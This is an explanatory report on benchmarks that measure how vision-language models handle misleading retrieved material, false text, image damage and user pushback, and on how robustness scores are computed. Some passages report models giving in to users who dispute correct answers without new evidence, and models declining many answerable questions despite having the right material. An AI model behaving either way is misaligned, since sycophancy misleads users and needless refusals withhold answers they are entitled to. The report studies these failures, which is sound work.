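Many questions about a picture need knowledge from outside it. A system may recognise a building in a photograph, search an encyclopedia for it and pass the results to the model along with the question. If the search returns pages about something else, they can mislead the model even when everything in them is true.

Moratelli, Davis and colleagues tested 20 models on such questions in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (ACL 2026). Their benchmark, VLM-DeflectionBench, has 2,775 samples from six existing collections. To ensure that the questions needed retrieval, they gave each one to four open-weight models without retrieved material and kept only those that all four got wrong, about 5% of the total. They then paired each question with material containing the answer and with distractors, which are similar-looking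 passages or images that do not contain it. They discarded a distractor if any of the four models answered correctly from it, and a question if none could answer it even with the right material.

Each model then faces the same questions in four scenarios:

- no retrieved material, so the model has only the question, any image that belongs to it and its own memory
- only the material with the answer
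- that material mixed with distractors
- only distractors, where the model should decline

GPT-4o graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and agreed with human graders more than 92% of the time. In the main test, each question came with two distractors, an instruction to rely on the material, and a recommendation to decline to answer if unsure. The table gives results for six of the models, in per cent.

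| Model | Memory: correct | Right material: correct | Right material: declined | Mixed: correct | Distractors only: declined | Distractors only: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.7 | 73.1 | 14.3 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.0 | 59.8 | 26.3 | 51.0 | 76.1 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7 | 49.1 | 41.7 | 32.1 | 88.3 | 11.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 2.5 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 23.5 | 83.8 | 15.6 |
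| Ovis2-16B | 4.0 | 64.4 | 4.2 | 61.1 | 24.2 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.2 | 61.0 | 5.1 | 45.2 | 13.7 | 83.9 |

Without the separate memory scenario, some of GPT-5's correct answers in the mixed scenario would look like resistance to distractors, when the model may have known the answers beforehand. The open-weight models scored low on memory mostly because the team kept only questions that four such models had failed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done better because the source collections were in their training data, as Moratelli and colleagues suggest, but they may also just know more.

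GPT-5's accuracy falls from 23.7% with no material to 4.1% with only distractors (irrelevant material). So on at least 19.6% of the questions, it answered correctly without material but not with distractors. Declining must account for part of this, because GPT-5 declined 1.5% of the questions without material and 61.2% with distractors. Under an instruction to rely on the material, declining is the correct response for the benchmark, but it leaves a user who wanted the answer worse off.

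No model handles all four scenarios well. Claude Opus 4 is the best at declining when it has only distractors, but it also declines 42% of the questions when given the right material. Ovis2-16B does only slightly worse when distractors are added to the right material, but it answers incorrectly 72% of the time when it has only distractors. Increasing the number of distractors from one to ten lowers Ovis2-16B's score in the mixed scenario from 59.8% to 35.9% and Claude Opus 4's from 42.2% to 27.4%.

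VLM-DeflectionBench counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination, including answers copied from a distractor, so it can't show how often the models followed the misleading material. The two copying measures in VisualTextTrap are meant to track this.

This matters for one of the paper's main claims, that misleading text overrides correct visual evidence. The claim rests on 266 questions whose answer is in a retrieved image. The model Keye-1.5-8B answered 9.4% of these correctly when the distractors were other images, and 0.9% when they were text. But the share of questions it declined rose from 19.2% with image distractors to 82.8% with text, and its incorrect answers fell from 71.4% to 16.3%. It mostly stopped answering rather than giving answers based on the misleading text. Claude Opus 4 shows a similar but smaller change, from 35.3% correct with image distractors to 28.9% with text.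 The results still show that models make poor use of answers in retrieved images. When the answer was in retrieved text, Claude Opus 4 scored above 80% whatever the distractors were, although those were different questions.

### Text that has nothing to do with the question

When a false sentence lowers accuracy, the cause may be the extra text rather than its falsehood. Language models give higher probability to words that have already appeared in their input, even random ones, an effect called contextual entrainment. If a benchmark compares false text only with no text, the results cannot show whether accuracy fell because of this effect or because the model treated the false claim as true.

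*ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal and Das, 2026) can help separate the effect of contradictory text from the effect of added text in general. The first part of its dataset has 800 images, each with a question and eight types of added text. For example, one image shows a doormat that reads "welcome", and the question asks what the mat says. The added text can be true and about the scene (the doormat is in front of the doorway), false of this mat but possible for another (it reads "DEPARTURE"), or false of every mat (mats reduce weight when stepped on). It can also be true but irrelevant (the largest planet is Jupiter) or a single unrelated word ("Jupiter"). If the sentence about Jupiter lowers a model's accuracy as much as the "DEPARTURE" sentence does, the contradiction did not cause the drop.

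The second part reverses the roles. Its 700 questions can be answered from general knowledge, such as which large grey animal has a trunk and tusks. The added item is a picture, in this example of an elephant, a rhinoceros or a truck. This part tests whether the picture changes the answer the model would have given without it.

Goyal and Das deliberately report no model results, so their dataset does not yet show how much of the damage from false text comes from its content. VisualTextTrap's level 1 sentences come closest to a condition with irrelevant text, but they are still about the video.

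### When the text is right

A model can do well on most of these tests by ignoring the added material. In real use, however, text that contradicts the image is sometimes correct. For example, with the number 14 blurred on the IRCoT QA bar in the SciFigBench chart, a model might estimate 12 from the bar's height. If the caption gives 14, the model should change its answer, because the caption is better evidence than a rough reading of a damaged image unless there is a reason to distrust it.

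A model can resist false captions perfectly by ignoring all captions, and only a test that includes true captions can reveal this. Suppose one model ignores captions and answers 80 of 100 questions correctly from the images, whether the captions are true, false or absent. A second model also scores 80 without captions, but it weighs captions against the image and scores 76 when they are false and 95 when they are true. A test with only false captions ranks the first model higher, although the second would be more useful wherever most captions are true.

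VisualTextTrap includes both true and false text. On LLaVA-Video clips, the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy with true text and with false text was 0.3% of its accuracy without text. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap was 82% of its accuracy without text. A model that sees the video clearly and needs no help should get a result like Gemini's, but so would a model that ignores the text entirely. One could distinguish the two by checking whether true text corrects the answers that the model gets wrong without text.

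The retrieval experiments show more directly how excessive caution reduces accuracy. Moratelli and colleagues varied how firmly the prompt told models to decline when unsure. The strictest instruction made Mistral Small 3.1 reject good evidence along with bad. With only distractors available, the model declined 98.2% of questions, up from 57.6% without such an instruction, but when the right material was mixed in with the distractors, its accuracy fell from 57.7% to 9.2%. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell much less, from 37.7% to 32.0%, so the size of the loss depends on the model.

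A user who disputes a model's answer presents the same problem. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby (2026) asked models for moral judgements about images, then disputed their answers without offering new evidence. Models that corrected more of their errors after the objection also introduced more new ones. This is partly arithmetic, because when there are only two possible verdicts, a model that always gives in will correct every wrong answer and spoil every right one.

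Switches from right to wrong were much more common than the reverse. This imbalance could arise even if objections were equally likely to reverse right and wrong answers, because a model that is usually right has more right answers to reverse. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, reversing a quarter of each produces 20 new errors and only five corrections. The switching rate therefore has to be computed separately for answers that were right at first and answers that were wrong.

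Rabby also found that prompting models to reason step by step from the image cut sycophancy from 61.00% to 2.17% on one of the two test sets. A model that never changed its answer would score zero, so a figure like 2.17% can't be judged an improvement without the correction rate.

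## How is a resistance rate computed, and how do its versions differ?

A resistance rate measures how much of a model's clean performance remains when its input is damaged. The basic version divides one accuracy by another:

resistance rate = accuracy under the induced condition ÷ clean accuracy

A rate of 1 means accuracy did not fall, and a rate of 0.8 means the model gave four correct answers on damaged inputs for every five on clean ones.

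Dividing by clean accuracy accounts for the different levels models start from. A model that falls from 90% to 72% and one that falls from 45% to 27% both drop 18 points, but the first loses a fifth of its correct answers and the second loses two fifths. Cheng and colleagues divide for this reason in OCR-Robust, their benchmark of 812 questions about text, charts and tables in damaged images. Dividing makes models easier to compare, but the result no longer shows how accurate each one is.

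### Two models and 1,000 questions

In an invented example, two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, first with clean images and then with degraded ones.

| Number of questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when clean | 900 | 750 |
| Correct when clean and when degraded | 690 | 640 |
| Wrong when clean, correct when degraded | 30 | 35 |
| Correct when degraded | 720 | 675 |

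Model A's resistance rate is 720 ÷ 900 = 0.80 and Model B's is 675 ÷ 750 = 0.90. B has the higher rate, but A answers 45 more of the degraded questions correctly. A is also more accurate on any mixture of these clean and degraded images. If a share d of the images is degraded, A's accuracy is 90 − 18d per cent and B's is 75 − 7.5d per cent, so A's lead shrinks from 15 percentage points when d is 0 to 4.5 when d is 1.

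B's higher rate means that its clean accuracy is a better guide to its accuracy on degraded images. A buyer who saw only the clean scores would overestimate accuracy on degraded images by 18 points for A and 7.5 for B. B might also overtake A under heavier damage than the test included, but the rates alone are not enough to tell.

### Names, signs and gains

These scores have no standard name or formula. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) calls the basic ratio "relative robustness" (RR). *SHALE* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the exact term "Resistance Rate", also abbreviated RR, for a score that follows individual questions. Qi and colleagues report a "Hallucination Resistance Rate" for VisualTextTrap, their benchmark of false text laid over videos. This rate is plain accuracy under false text, with no further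 division, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 72.8% on LLaVA-Video clips doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost.

"Flip rate" is just as ambiguous. Hendrycks and Dietterich use it to mean how often a classifier's label changes when an image changes slightly, relative to the older classifier AlexNet. In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), it means how often a misleading conversation leads a model to give the planted false answer.

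Some papers report the loss instead of what remains. Qi and colleagues use an "interference cost ratio", and Chen and colleagues use "MVI-Sensitivity" in MVI-Bench, their benchmark of misleading scenes:

interference cost ratio = 1 − (accuracy with false text ÷ clean accuracy)

MVI-Sensitivity = |normal accuracy − misleading accuracy| ÷ normal accuracy

Both formulas give 0.20 for Model A and 0.10 for Model B, and lower is better. They differ when damage raises accuracy. If accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, the basic ratio is 1.10 and the cost ratio is −0.10, but MVI-Sensitivity is 0.10, the same as for a fall to 45%. This did not affect the main comparison in MVI-Bench, where accuracy always fell. On a benchmark with small or mixed effects, MVI-Sensitivity would make some improvements look like fragility.

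These scores give the net loss in accuracy as a share of normal accuracy, so they shouldn't be read as the share of answers that changed. Model A's score is 0.20, but 240 of its 1,000 answers switched between right and wrong (210 became wrong and 30 became right). Chen and colleagues interpret Molmo-7B's sensitivity of 48.69% as meaning that misleading cues affected nearly half of its responses, which the formula doesn't support.

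The absolute drop and the cost ratio can be checked against each other because they are computed from the same two accuracies. Both are positive only if accuracy fell, so they must have the same sign. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on VideoMME clips, however, Qi and colleagues report a drop of 0.7 points and a cost ratio of −1.6%. Either at least one of these figures is wrong, or the two cover different questions.

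### Following individual questions

SHALE has more than 30,000 pairs of computer-generated images and instructions. It tests hallucination, which Yan and colleagues define as plausible content that contradicts the input or established facts. Their Resistance Rate is a kept-correct rate:

kept-correct rate = questions answered correctly both times ÷ questions answered correctly when clean

For free-form answers and image descriptions, "correct" means that a judging model found no hallucination in the reply.

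Model A keeps 690 of its 900 correct answers, a rate of 0.767, and Model B keeps 640 of 750, a rate of 0.853. Both figures are below the basic ratios because newly correct answers no longer make up for lost ones. The exact relation is:

resistance rate = kept-correct rate + (newly correct answers ÷ correct answers when clean)

For A, that is 0.767 + 30 ÷ 900 = 0.80.

The choice between the two scores can reverse a ranking. On SHALE's yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the older open model InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B had a clean accuracy of 69.8%. Its average over ten damaged conditions was 65.6%, which gives a ratio of 0.94. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 93.5% to an average of 84.6%, a ratio of 0.91. But the kept-correct rates that Yan and colleagues report are 0.857 for InstructBLIP and 0.869 for Gemini. InstructBLIP lost a larger share of its correct answers and made up for more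 of them with new ones, some of which were probably lucky guesses. (Two of the ten conditions include adversarial noise, computed against a separate vision encoder.)

The gap between the ratio and the kept-correct rate is much wider for free-form answers and descriptions. For the model Otter, 44.8% of replies to clean images were free of hallucination, compared with an average of 39.9% under four kinds of image damage. The ratio is 0.89, but the kept-correct rate is only 0.527. Out of 1,000 replies, about 448 were free of hallucination on clean images. With damaged images, about 212 of those contained hallucinations, while about 163 others no longer did.

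Image damage is an unlikely cause of so many improvements. Perhaps Otter's replies vary from run to run, or the judging model grades similar replies differently. Either would also lower the kept-correct rate, even on undamaged images. Running the clean images twice would measure this effect. If Otter kept only 60% of its good replies on the second run, most of the apparent loss would come from this variation.

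Each model's kept-correct rate also covers a different set of questions. Model A's 900 correct answers probably include harder questions than Model B's 750, and a model may be less likely to keep its correct answers on hard questions. Suppose that A answered all of B's 750 questions correctly, plus 150 others. If A kept 640 correct answers on the shared questions and 50 on the others, its total would be the 690 in the table. Both models would then have a rate of 0.853 on the shared questions, and A's lower overall rate would come entirely from the 150 questions that B had not answered correctly.

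Comparing two models only on questions that both answered correctly in their clean form avoids this. Sun and colleagues use such matched questions to compare models trained for long step-by-step reasoning with their base models. Their own benchmark, Distract-Bench, has 506 questions whose images contain an added detail that is true but irrelevant.

On Distract-Bench, the basic ratio and the kept-correct rate rank R1-OneVision and OpenVLThinker, both built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in opposite orders. OpenVLThinker is less resistant by the basic ratio, at 7.7 percentage points below the base model compared with 6.9 for R1-OneVision. R1-OneVision is less resistant by the kept-correct rate, at 14.2 points below the base model compared with 4.8 for OpenVLThinker.

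### Correcting for guesses

Random guessing gets 25% on four-option questions, which sets a floor for the resistance rate that is higher for models with lower clean accuracy. If Model A guessed on every degraded image, its rate would be 0.28. A model with a clean accuracy of 30% would have a respectable-looking rate of 0.83 even if it were only guessing on the degraded images.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChEF*, an evaluation framework for multimodal models, subtract the accuracy of random guessing from both parts of the ratio:

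chance-corrected rate = (accuracy under damage − chance) ÷ (clean accuracy − chance)

Model A's rate falls to (72 − 25) ÷ (90 − 25) = 0.72, and Model B's falls by less, to (67.5 − 25) ÷ (75 − 25) = 0.85.

The correction assumes that a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75. For Model A, k is 86.7% on clean images and 62.7% on degraded ones, and dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.72 again. Under this assumption, the chance-corrected rate is the share of the questions the model can answer from clean images that it can still answer from degraded ones.

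Models often don't guess at random when they lack the evidence. They can rule out one or two options or use clues in the question's wording, and accuracy with the image withheld is then a better floor than chance. A model may also score below chance because something misled it. In VisualTextTrap, Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 12.1% of TemporalBench questions correctly when false text was on the screen. Its reported drop and cost ratio imply a clean accuracy of about 62%, so its chance-corrected rate would be about −0.35. A negative rate suggests that the model was misled, since losing access to the evidence would not by itself push accuracy below chance.

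Chance correction makes sense only for models that start clearly above chance, because the rate becomes unstable when its denominator, the model's margin over chance, is small. In ChEF's standard tests, Kosmos-2 scored 32.8% on MMBench, where random choice gets 27.6%, so each lost point of accuracy lowers its rate by 0.19. For InstructBLIP, which scored 65.7%, each lost point lowers the rate by less than 0.03. On ScienceQA, Kosmos-2 scored 34.6%, slightly below the 35.8% from random choice. If damage lowered that score to 33.4%, the formula would give a rate of 2.0, as though the model had become twice as good.

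### The average and the worst condition

Most benchmarks include several kinds of damage, so each model has many ratios. OCR-Robust has five kinds at three severities, and Cheng and colleagues summarise the resulting 15 ratios with two scores:

Relative Corruption Retention (RCR) = average over all conditions of (accuracy under damage ÷ clean accuracy), with each ratio capped at 1

Worst-Case Retention (WCR) = lowest accuracy under any condition ÷ clean accuracy

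WCR serves the same purpose as the worst-case drop in VLM-RobustBench. Model A's 72% could be the average of 80%, 72% and 64% under three kinds of damage, or of 88%, 86% and 42%. The average retention is 0.80 in both cases, but the worst-case retention is 0.71 in the first and 0.47 in the second. Measured gaps can be nearly as large. On OCR-Robust's charts, tables and geometry diagrams, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking has an RCR of 0.88 and a WCR of 0.58.

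Both scores depend heavily on which conditions are tested. Cheng and colleagues first piloted 18 kinds of damage on six models and 100 questions, using an automatic measure of perceptual difference to equalise the strength of the damage. The five kinds they then selected, such as glass blur and motion blur, left the models with an average of 70% of their clean accuracy. The five mildest, which include fog and frost, would have left them with 96%. As with the filtered image pairs in MVI-Bench, the results are better for comparing models than for predicting losses in ordinary use.

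The worst case also depends on the list of conditions, since adding a condition can lower it but never raise it. A WCR over 15 conditions is therefore not comparable with one over the 133 settings of VLM-RobustBench. The minimum also tends to come from a condition where the model scored low by chance, so even a model unaffected by the damage would usually score a little below 1.

The cap has a similar effect on the average. If a model's accuracy is 2% above its clean level in half the conditions and 2% below in the other half, the average is 1 without the cap and 0.99 with it, because the gains count as 1 and the losses as 0.98. This bias is small, but it is about as large as the gap between some of the best models.

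A resistance rate over several benchmarks can be either the ratio of the average accuracies or the average of each benchmark's ratio. Both are valid, but they are not interchangeable because they can give different values. Sun and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on two mathematical benchmarks fell from 46.6% to 40.2% under image damage. Dividing these figures gives 0.863, but the paper lists a relative robustness of 0.899. They probably averaged the two benchmarks' ratios, which gives a hard benchmark as much influence as an easy one. For example, if accuracy stays at 20% on one benchmark and falls from 80% to 60% on another, the average of the ratios is 0.875 and the ratio of the averages is 0.80.

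### Errors relative to a reference model

ImageNet-C, the 2019 benchmark for image classifiers, has a different way to combine conditions of unequal difficulty. Hendrycks and Dietterich count errors instead of correct answers and divide by the errors of AlexNet. For each kind of damage:

corruption error = sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities

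The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average corruption error over the 15 kinds of damage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps damage that is hard for every classifier, as fog often is, from dominating the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work.

Unlike a resistance rate, mCE rewards accuracy on damaged images wherever it comes from. A classifier can improve its score just by making fewer errors on all images, clean ones included. To isolate the effect of damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a second version that first subtracts the clean error rate:

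relative corruption error = sum over the severities of (error rate − clean error rate) ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

The increase in error rate equals the absolute drop in accuracy, so this score compares a classifier's accuracy drop with AlexNet's. Despite its name, it does not divide by the classifier's own clean performance.

One version can show improvement while the other shows a decline. ResNet-50, a later design, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). Its mCE was 76.7%, so it was also better on damaged images, but by a smaller margin. On the relative version, Hendrycks and Dietterich found no real progress from AlexNet to the ResNet models, and possibly a decline.

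The two invented models also rank differently under corruption error and its relative version, both of which are better when lower. Suppose a reference model's error rate rises from 40% on the clean images to 60% on the degraded ones. Corruption error divides each model's error rate on the degraded images by that 60%. Model A's rate of 28% gives 0.47 and Model B's 32.5% gives 0.54, so A ranks first. The relative version divides each model's increase in error by the reference model's increase of 20 points. A's increase of 18 points gives 0.90 and B's 7.5 gives 0.38, so B ranks first.

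### A composite index

OCR-Robust also combines clean accuracy and the two retention scores into a single number, the Corruption Robustness Index (CRI):

CRI = cube root of (clean accuracy × RCR × WCR)

The formula includes clean accuracy, as a fraction between 0 and 1, because retention alone can make a weak system look reliable. A pipeline that extracts text and passes it to GPT-5.1 kept 98% of its clean accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams, but that accuracy was only 26%. Because the three factors are multiplied, a very low value in one pulls down the whole index, whereas in an ordinary average the other two could compensate.

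Suppose that Model A scores 80%, 72% and 64% under three kinds of damage, and Model B scores 70%, 67.5% and 65%. These scores match the averages in the example. Model A's index is the cube root of 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.711, or 0.80. Model B's is the cube root of 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.867, or 0.84. Model B's index is higher because two of the three factors measure retention, and Model B does better on both.

The formula has a less obvious consequence. RCR and WCR each contain a division by clean accuracy, so if no ratio reaches the cap, the product simplifies:

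CRI³ = average accuracy under damage × worst accuracy under damage ÷ clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is in the denominator. If Model A improved from 90% to 95% on clean images and stayed the same on damaged ones, its index would fall from 0.80 to 0.79. Cheng and colleagues intended the index to balance clean ability against robustness, but when two models have the same results under damage, the one that does worse on clean images scores higher.

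The result depends on the weights. If clean accuracy had half the weight and the two retention scores a quarter each, clean accuracy would cancel out, and the index would depend only on accuracy under damage. Model A would then score 0.82 and Model B 0.81, so the ranking would reverse. With even more weight on clean accuracy, higher clean accuracy would raise the index. No property of the models determines which weights are right, so a composite ranking partly reflects its designers' priorities.

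### Which score suits which decision

Someone choosing a model mostly needs its accuracy on the images it will receive, and no resistance rate can replace that. The other scores help with other decisions. The table uses the same two models, with the three kinds of damage from the composite example.

| Decision | Useful score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model to install | Accuracy under damage | 72% | 67.5% |
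| Whether to pay for better cameras or scans | Absolute drop | 18 points | 7.5 points |
| How far to rely on a clean benchmark score | Resistance rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| The same, for multiple-choice tests | Chance-corrected rate | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Whether correct answers survive a poorer copy of the same image | Kept-correct rate | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Whether one kind of damage could cause a collapse | Worst-case retention | 0.71 | 0.87 |

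The absolute drop is useful for spending decisions because it converts directly into a number of errors. Replacing 10,000 degraded images with clean ones would give Model A 1,800 more correct answers and Model B 750 more. Better cameras are therefore worth more to a user of Model A, the less resistant model.

Worst-case retention should be reported with accuracy. A's retention of 0.71 is much lower than B's 0.87, but their accuracies under the worst kind of damage are almost equal, at 64% and 65%. A leads by 4.5 points in the average over all three kinds, but B is slightly better at a site where nearly all the images have the worst kind. An average weighted by how often each kind of damage occurs, as Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest, would identify the better model both at that site and where all three kinds are equally common.

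## Do models that score higher on clean inputs resist damage better?

In the invented example, Model A was more accurate than Model B on both clean and degraded images but lost a larger share of its accuracy. Accuracy on clean images can therefore predict accuracy on degraded images without predicting how much accuracy a model will lose. Evidence against one of these predictions is not necessarily evidence against the other.

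People choosing a model need to know how far they can trust a ranking by clean scores. Papers most often reject the stronger claim that high clean accuracy guarantees robustness. Cheng and colleagues conclude from OCR-Robust that higher clean accuracy does not necessarily mean stronger robustness, and Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, reach much the same conclusion from scientific questions. However, few people choosing a model expect such a guarantee, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove it.

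### The straight line in image classification

The best evidence for a strong link comes from image classifiers. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained classifiers with different designs, training set sizes and settings. They tested each one on images like those in its training set and on images that differed in some way, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many kinds of difference, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line:

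Φ⁻¹(accuracy on changed images) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary images)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% is a larger change than a rise from 50% to 55%. The constants a and b depend on how the images changed.

For 790 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the line accounted for 99.0% of the variation in rescaled accuracy under synthetic fog. For 219 ImageNet classifiers tested on a newly collected set of similar photographs, it accounted for 99.6%. Training for longer or on more data moved a classifier along the line.

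A line can predict accuracy on the changed images perfectly whether better models lose less accuracy or more. If the slope b is 1 and the intercept a is −0.5, a classifier with 80% accuracy falls to 63% and one with 95% falls to 87%, so the better classifier loses less. If b is 0.3 and a is 0.2, they fall to 67% and 76%, so the better one loses more.

The exceptions are especially relevant to image damage. Scores followed the line much less closely under Gaussian noise, one of the most common filters in robustness benchmarks. They also failed to follow it on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Classifiers that scored 95% on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance on a yes-or-no question, to 95% on slides from the new hospital.

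### Robustness beyond what the clean score predicts

If most classifiers follow a line, a high score on changed images may reflect only general ability. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed images − accuracy expected from the clean score

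The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to 78 standard ImageNet classifiers, which were trained without special measures to improve robustness. In the paper's example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. Suppose standard models typically fall from 80% to 70% and from 90% to 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4, although the second is slightly more accurate on the changed images. A resistance rate compares a model with its own clean performance, whereas effective robustness compares it with other models of the same clean accuracy.

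Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions and found few that did better on naturally different photographs than their accuracy on the standard test set predicted. The main exceptions had much larger and more varied training sets, but their gains were small and unreliable. One classifier trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories scored 2.1 points above its predicted accuracy, while another trained on 300 million images from Google scored 0.2 points below.

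Effective robustness can also rise while a model becomes less accurate. In a test on neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained against adversarial attacks scored an average of 6.7 points above the line. But the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 without this training.

These results apply to VLMs only to a limited extent, for two reasons. Developers train VLMs on varied and often undisclosed data, so there is no obvious group of standard models to use for fitting the expected accuracy. Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to synthetic damage was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural changes, and the VLM benchmarks below all use images damaged with software.

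### Documents, charts and tables

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 systems on OCR-Robust, which is enough to test both predictions. The systems were Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without thinking mode, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, 12 open-weight models, and two pipelines that extract the text and pass it to a language model. The benchmark has 482 questions about documents, receipts, handwriting and other text, and 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

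The table gives rank correlations calculated for this report from the published results. A negative value means that models ranked higher on one measure tend to rank lower on the other.

| Clean accuracy compared with | Documents and other text | Charts, tables and geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy under damage | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy in the worst condition | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Average share of clean accuracy kept | 0.67 | −0.17 |
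| Share kept in the worst condition | 0.76 | 0.05 |

Clean scores predict accuracy under damage very well for both kinds of material. Higher clean scores also predict smaller losses on documents, but not on charts, tables and geometry. The two pipelines don't explain the lack of a link there, since excluding them raises the value only from 0.05 to 0.20.

The values in the first two rows are high partly because accuracy under damage is clean accuracy multiplied by the share kept, and the systems differ much more in clean accuracy than in the average share they keep. On charts, tables and geometry, clean accuracy ranges from 26% to 78%, while the average share kept ranges from 0.84 to 0.98. Differences in resistance are usually too small to change the ranking. A buyer can therefore still use the clean ranking, but the correlation is not evidence that systems with higher clean accuracy resist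 damage better.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 differ in the same way as Models A and B. On clean documents, GPT-5.2 scores 74.7% and GPT-5.1 scores 60.6%. GPT-5.2 keeps 91% of its accuracy on average, compared with 99% for GPT-5.1, and the 95% confidence intervals for these shares do not overlap. But GPT-5.2 still scores higher in its worst condition (about 60%) than GPT-5.1 does in its worst condition (53%).

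On charts, tables and geometry, the order of two strong models reverses when each is judged by its worst condition, which may differ between them. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking has the highest clean accuracy on the 330 questions, 78.2%, against 71.5% for Gemini 3 Flash without thinking mode. Both average about 70% across all the damaged conditions, but in its worst condition the Qwen model falls to 49%, while Gemini falls to 62%. Higher clean accuracy therefore guarantees neither higher accuracy on damaged inputs nor a smaller loss.

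Charts, tables and geometry are also more fragile overall than documents. In the worst condition, the systems keep an average of 68% of their clean accuracy on this structured material, compared with 83% on documents. A major cause is colour shift, which moves the red, green and blue layers of an image apart by three to five pixels. At its strongest setting, several models lose over 40% of their clean accuracy on the structured material.

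Cheng and colleagues suggest that charts and tables depend more on fine visual detail. That is plausible, but image size could also explain part of the gap. The shift is a fixed number of pixels, so the same filter damages the chart images more if they are smaller than the document scans.

Most of these results come from tests that apply one kind of damage at a time, whereas a photographed receipt may be blurred, crumpled and badly lit. In a small test of combined damage on documents, pixelation and snow together lowered GPT-5.1's score by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. For the other pairs that could be compared, the combined loss was 0.7 to 1.5 times the sum. The test included only one model, so it can't show whether models would rank the same under combined damage as they do on clean inputs.

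### Scientific questions and doubtful clean scores

BRUCE asks multiple-choice questions about chemistry and mathematics while blur, low contrast, rotation or cropping gets progressively stronger. Rehman and Shafique summarise the effect with a Robustness Corruption Index (RCI), which is lower for more robust models. It averages four quantities:

- the share of clean accuracy lost
- the change in calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right
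- the loss of variety in its answers, which is large if the model starts choosing the same letter for most questions
- the rate at which correct answers become wrong, weighted by the type of failure

For models that don't supply confidence values, the index leaves out calibration and averages the other three quantities. The resulting scores are not quite comparable with those of other models, though Rehman and Shafique argue that they are directly comparable. If the calibration term is 0.10 and the other three are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.15, the same model behavior scores 0.15 with calibration and 0.17 without it.

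The table shows results for ScienceQA-Chemistry, as percentages except for the RCI. The last column shows results from a separate test that cuts away more and more of the image from one side.

| Model | Clean | Degraded | RCI | Cut from one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2 | 84.2 | 0.073 | 71.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1 | 84.0 | 0.065 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 80.3 | 0.100 | 70.0 |
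| ChemVLM-8B | 77.7 | 73.7 | 0.114 | 42.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5 | 43.6 | 0.348 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0 | 53.5 | 0.195 | 18.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 39.4 | 39.4 | 0.182 | 46.9 |

Clean accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on the degraded images and 0.79 with a better RCI (again this report's calculations). Its correlation with the share of accuracy kept is only 0.09, but rises to 0.75 without LLaVA-NeXT, whose accuracy did not change at all. Either that model made little use of the images or something went wrong in the test. On these questions, the models with higher clean scores mostly lost a smaller share of their accuracy.

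Rehman and Shafique draw the opposite conclusion from Claude Opus 4.7, which has the worst RCI. But the model ranks only fifth of seven on the clean images, so its poor RCI is consistent with the usual link between clean accuracy and robustness.

Claude's clean score is also hard to believe, because the model scores 10 points higher when part of the image is missing. On MMJEE-Chemistry, a harder set, it scores 0% on complete images and 13.6% on cut ones. Rehman and Shafique got 0% again in repeated runs and caution against treating it as an implementation error. But repeated runs can't rule out a mismatch between Claude's answer format and the program that extracts the option letter, since it would recur in every run.

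InternVL2.5-8B is the more convincing counterexample. It loses only one point under the main set of damage but half its accuracy when the image is cut from one side, falling from joint second to fifth. On MathVista's multiple-choice questions, it falls from first of five models (71.9%) to fourth (34.4%), while GPT-4.1 barely changes (60.2% to 59.7%). Cutting can remove the information needed for the answer, so these scores partly reflect how well a model guesses from the rest of the image. Still, they show that a ranking under blur may not hold when part of the image is missing.

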